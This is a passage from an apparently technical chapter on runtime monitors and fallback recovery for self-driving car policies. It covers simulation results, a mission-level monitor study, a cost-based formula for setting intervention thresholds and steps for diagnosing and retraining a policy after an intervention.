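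The team compared the original policy with one trained further alongside the routine. That training gave extra reward for safer recoveries, using a causal model that estimated from driving records how actions lead to collisions. In the last version below, the model also chose the recovery movement with the lowest estimated risk. Each figure is the average reward over 20 episodes.

| Version | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
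|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no recovery | 92 | 57 | −48 |
| Original policy with recovery | −44 | −4 | −67 |
| Retrained policy with recovery | 51 | 99 | −4 |
| Retrained policy, recovery chosen by risk | 34 | 70 | 32 |

Adding recovery to the original policy lowered the average reward in all three places, although the drop was statistically clear only on the straight road. After the recovery routine moved the car, the policy tended to repeat the actions that had got it stuck. Retraining helped, most clearly at the T-junction, but on the straight road the original policy without recovery still earned the most.

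The experiment can't show whether the causal model was responsible for the improvement. The retrained policy also had extra practice with the recovery routine, and the team didn't test a policy that had the practice without the causal model.

The retrained policy with recovery had 155% to 607% more collisions than the original policy alone. On the straight road, the average rose from 0.85 to 3.95 collisions per episode. Fatima and colleagues call these numbers too high for safe deployment, yet they also describe moderate increases in collisions as worthwhile when the total reward goes up. Operators shouldn't rely on total reward to decide whether more collisions are acceptable, because the reward formula may penalize collisions too lightly.

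The routine also starts only after something has gone wrong, so the study doesn't test a response to early warning. All the driving took place on one simulated map, in fixed weather. The study's most useful lesson for operators is to test the policy and the fallback together, including the moment when the policy regains control.

### Safe driving that breaks the mission

A fallback that checks only for collisions can let a self-driving car fail at its job. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a limited budget. They introduced faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, which may be safe for the next few seconds.

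One monitor predicts a car's movement and its progress through the mission several steps ahead. It rejects a command if any predicted state would be unsafe or make the mission impossible, and a cautious controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

In a small test, the commands came from a pretrained DQN (deep Q-network), a driving agent trained by a form of Q-learning. Each version ran 36 times:

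| Version | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 28% | None |
| DQN with a local safety shield | 25% | None |
| DQN with the mission monitor | 75% | 89% |

The shield was a Simplex-style fallback that looked only at immediate driving risks, so it couldn't detect a skipped checkpoint. The results don't include collisions, so they can't confirm that the shield kept the driving safe. The mission monitor had a large advantage because the simulator gave it the exact rules of the mission and the researchers chose faults that broke them. The DQN hadn't been trained for these missions, so its low score is unsurprising.

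A larger test with a rule-based planner shows why detection isn't enough. The monitor raised the share of completed missions from 44% to 73% over 108 runs. In all 30 analysed failures, the fallback controller had taken over but couldn't save the mission, and 24 of these failures involved unsafe driving. The cautious fallback controller could only slow down and follow its lane, which was often too little in dense traffic.

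### When is an intervention worth its cost?

Needless interventions delay passengers, wear out brakes and may cause accidents. Even with recovery planning, *AutoAgent0* triggered a recovery about 20 times per kilometre on Fail2Drive. In fault-free runs, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands at the prediction length they recommend. Operators can't prevent all needless interventions without missing real failures, so they need to compare the harm from each.

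Let *p* be the chance that a failure is about to happen, *M* its cost, *K* the cost of responding and *s* the share of failures that the response prevents. Doing nothing costs *pM* on average, while responding costs *K* + (1 − *s*)*pM*. Responding is cheaper when

p > K / (sM)

Here *K* is the loss from a false alarm, and *sM* is the part of the loss from a miss that responding would have avoided. Suppose a collision causes a loss of 10,000 units. Slowing down causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents half of collisions, while stopping on a motorway causes a loss of 200 units, including the risk of being hit from behind, and prevents 90%. The table applies these invented figures to the chances of failure from the earlier example of rare failures.

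| Situation | Chance of failure | Do nothing | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.01% | 1 | 1.5 | 200 |
| One monitor raises an alarm | 0.9% | 90 | 46 | 209 |
| Two independent monitors agree | 45% | 4,500 | 2,251 | 650 |

The car should carry on if there is no alarm, slow down after an alarm, and stop if two independent monitors both raise one. Stopping is better than doing nothing once the chance of failure passes 2.2%, but it is only better than slowing down once that chance passes 5%. Each response therefore needs its own threshold, which depends on the alternatives.

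The thresholds should also change with the place and the time left. If stopping in a quiet car park caused a loss of only 2 units, it would become the best response at a chance of about 0.025%. If an alarm came so late that braking could prevent only a tenth of collisions, the threshold for braking would be nine times as high as when braking prevents 90%. A driver who has seen many false alarms may also respond more slowly to the next one, which lowers *s*.

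This method needs a probability of failure, and a monitor's raw score usually isn't one. A score of 0.9 might mean a 1% chance of failure on the road. Operators can estimate the chance by counting how often scores in each range preceded a failure, but for rare crashes they will have to rely partly on simulation. How much weight to give a death or serious injury is an ethical and legal decision, and engineers shouldn't leave it implicit in a threshold.

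### Before the agent returns to work

After an intervention, engineers first have to find out what failed. They need the sensor data, the software version, the plans that the policy proposed, the monitor's scores and the actions of the fallback. A frozen policy makes diagnosis easier because they can replay the recorded inputs and compare its choices with the log:

- If the replay produces a different action, the cause may be a software fault or a delay.
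- If the action was sensible but the car responded badly, the machine probably needs repair.
- If the action was bad and the situation was unfamiliar, the policy may need new training examples.
- If the action was bad in a familiar situation, the training or the reward formula may be at fault.
- If nothing was wrong, the monitor may need a new threshold.

If worn brakes set off the alarm, engineers should repair the brakes rather than retrain the policy. Retraining might teach it to brake early, which would hide the wear until the brakes got worse. When the policy does need training, logs of interventions are valuable because they contain the situations it handled badly. Engineers should keep some of these situations out of training to test whether the policy also handles situations it was not trained on. They should also repeat the ordinary tests, since a policy that improves at one junction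 may get worse at another.

Alarm thresholds don't carry over from one policy to another, so engineers need to record a new reference dataset with the final retrained policy, in varied places and weather. They then have to reset every monitor and test it on separate healthy trips. A car will probably need more recordings than the few hundred episodes that were enough for the simulated running robot, because its conditions vary more.

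Before adopting the new dataset, engineers should compare it with the old one. Suppose each release earns one point less per trip than the last, and each becomes the reference for its own monitor. After ten releases, the car earns ten points less per trip, and no monitor has raised an alarm. Keeping a fixed set of test routes and an early reference dataset makes this slow decline visible. If the reward formula has changed, engineers have to rescore the old recordings with the new formula before comparing.

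The new version should then go to a small part of the fleet. Engineers should decide in advance how much violation-free driving they need before expanding the release, and which result would make them withdraw it.
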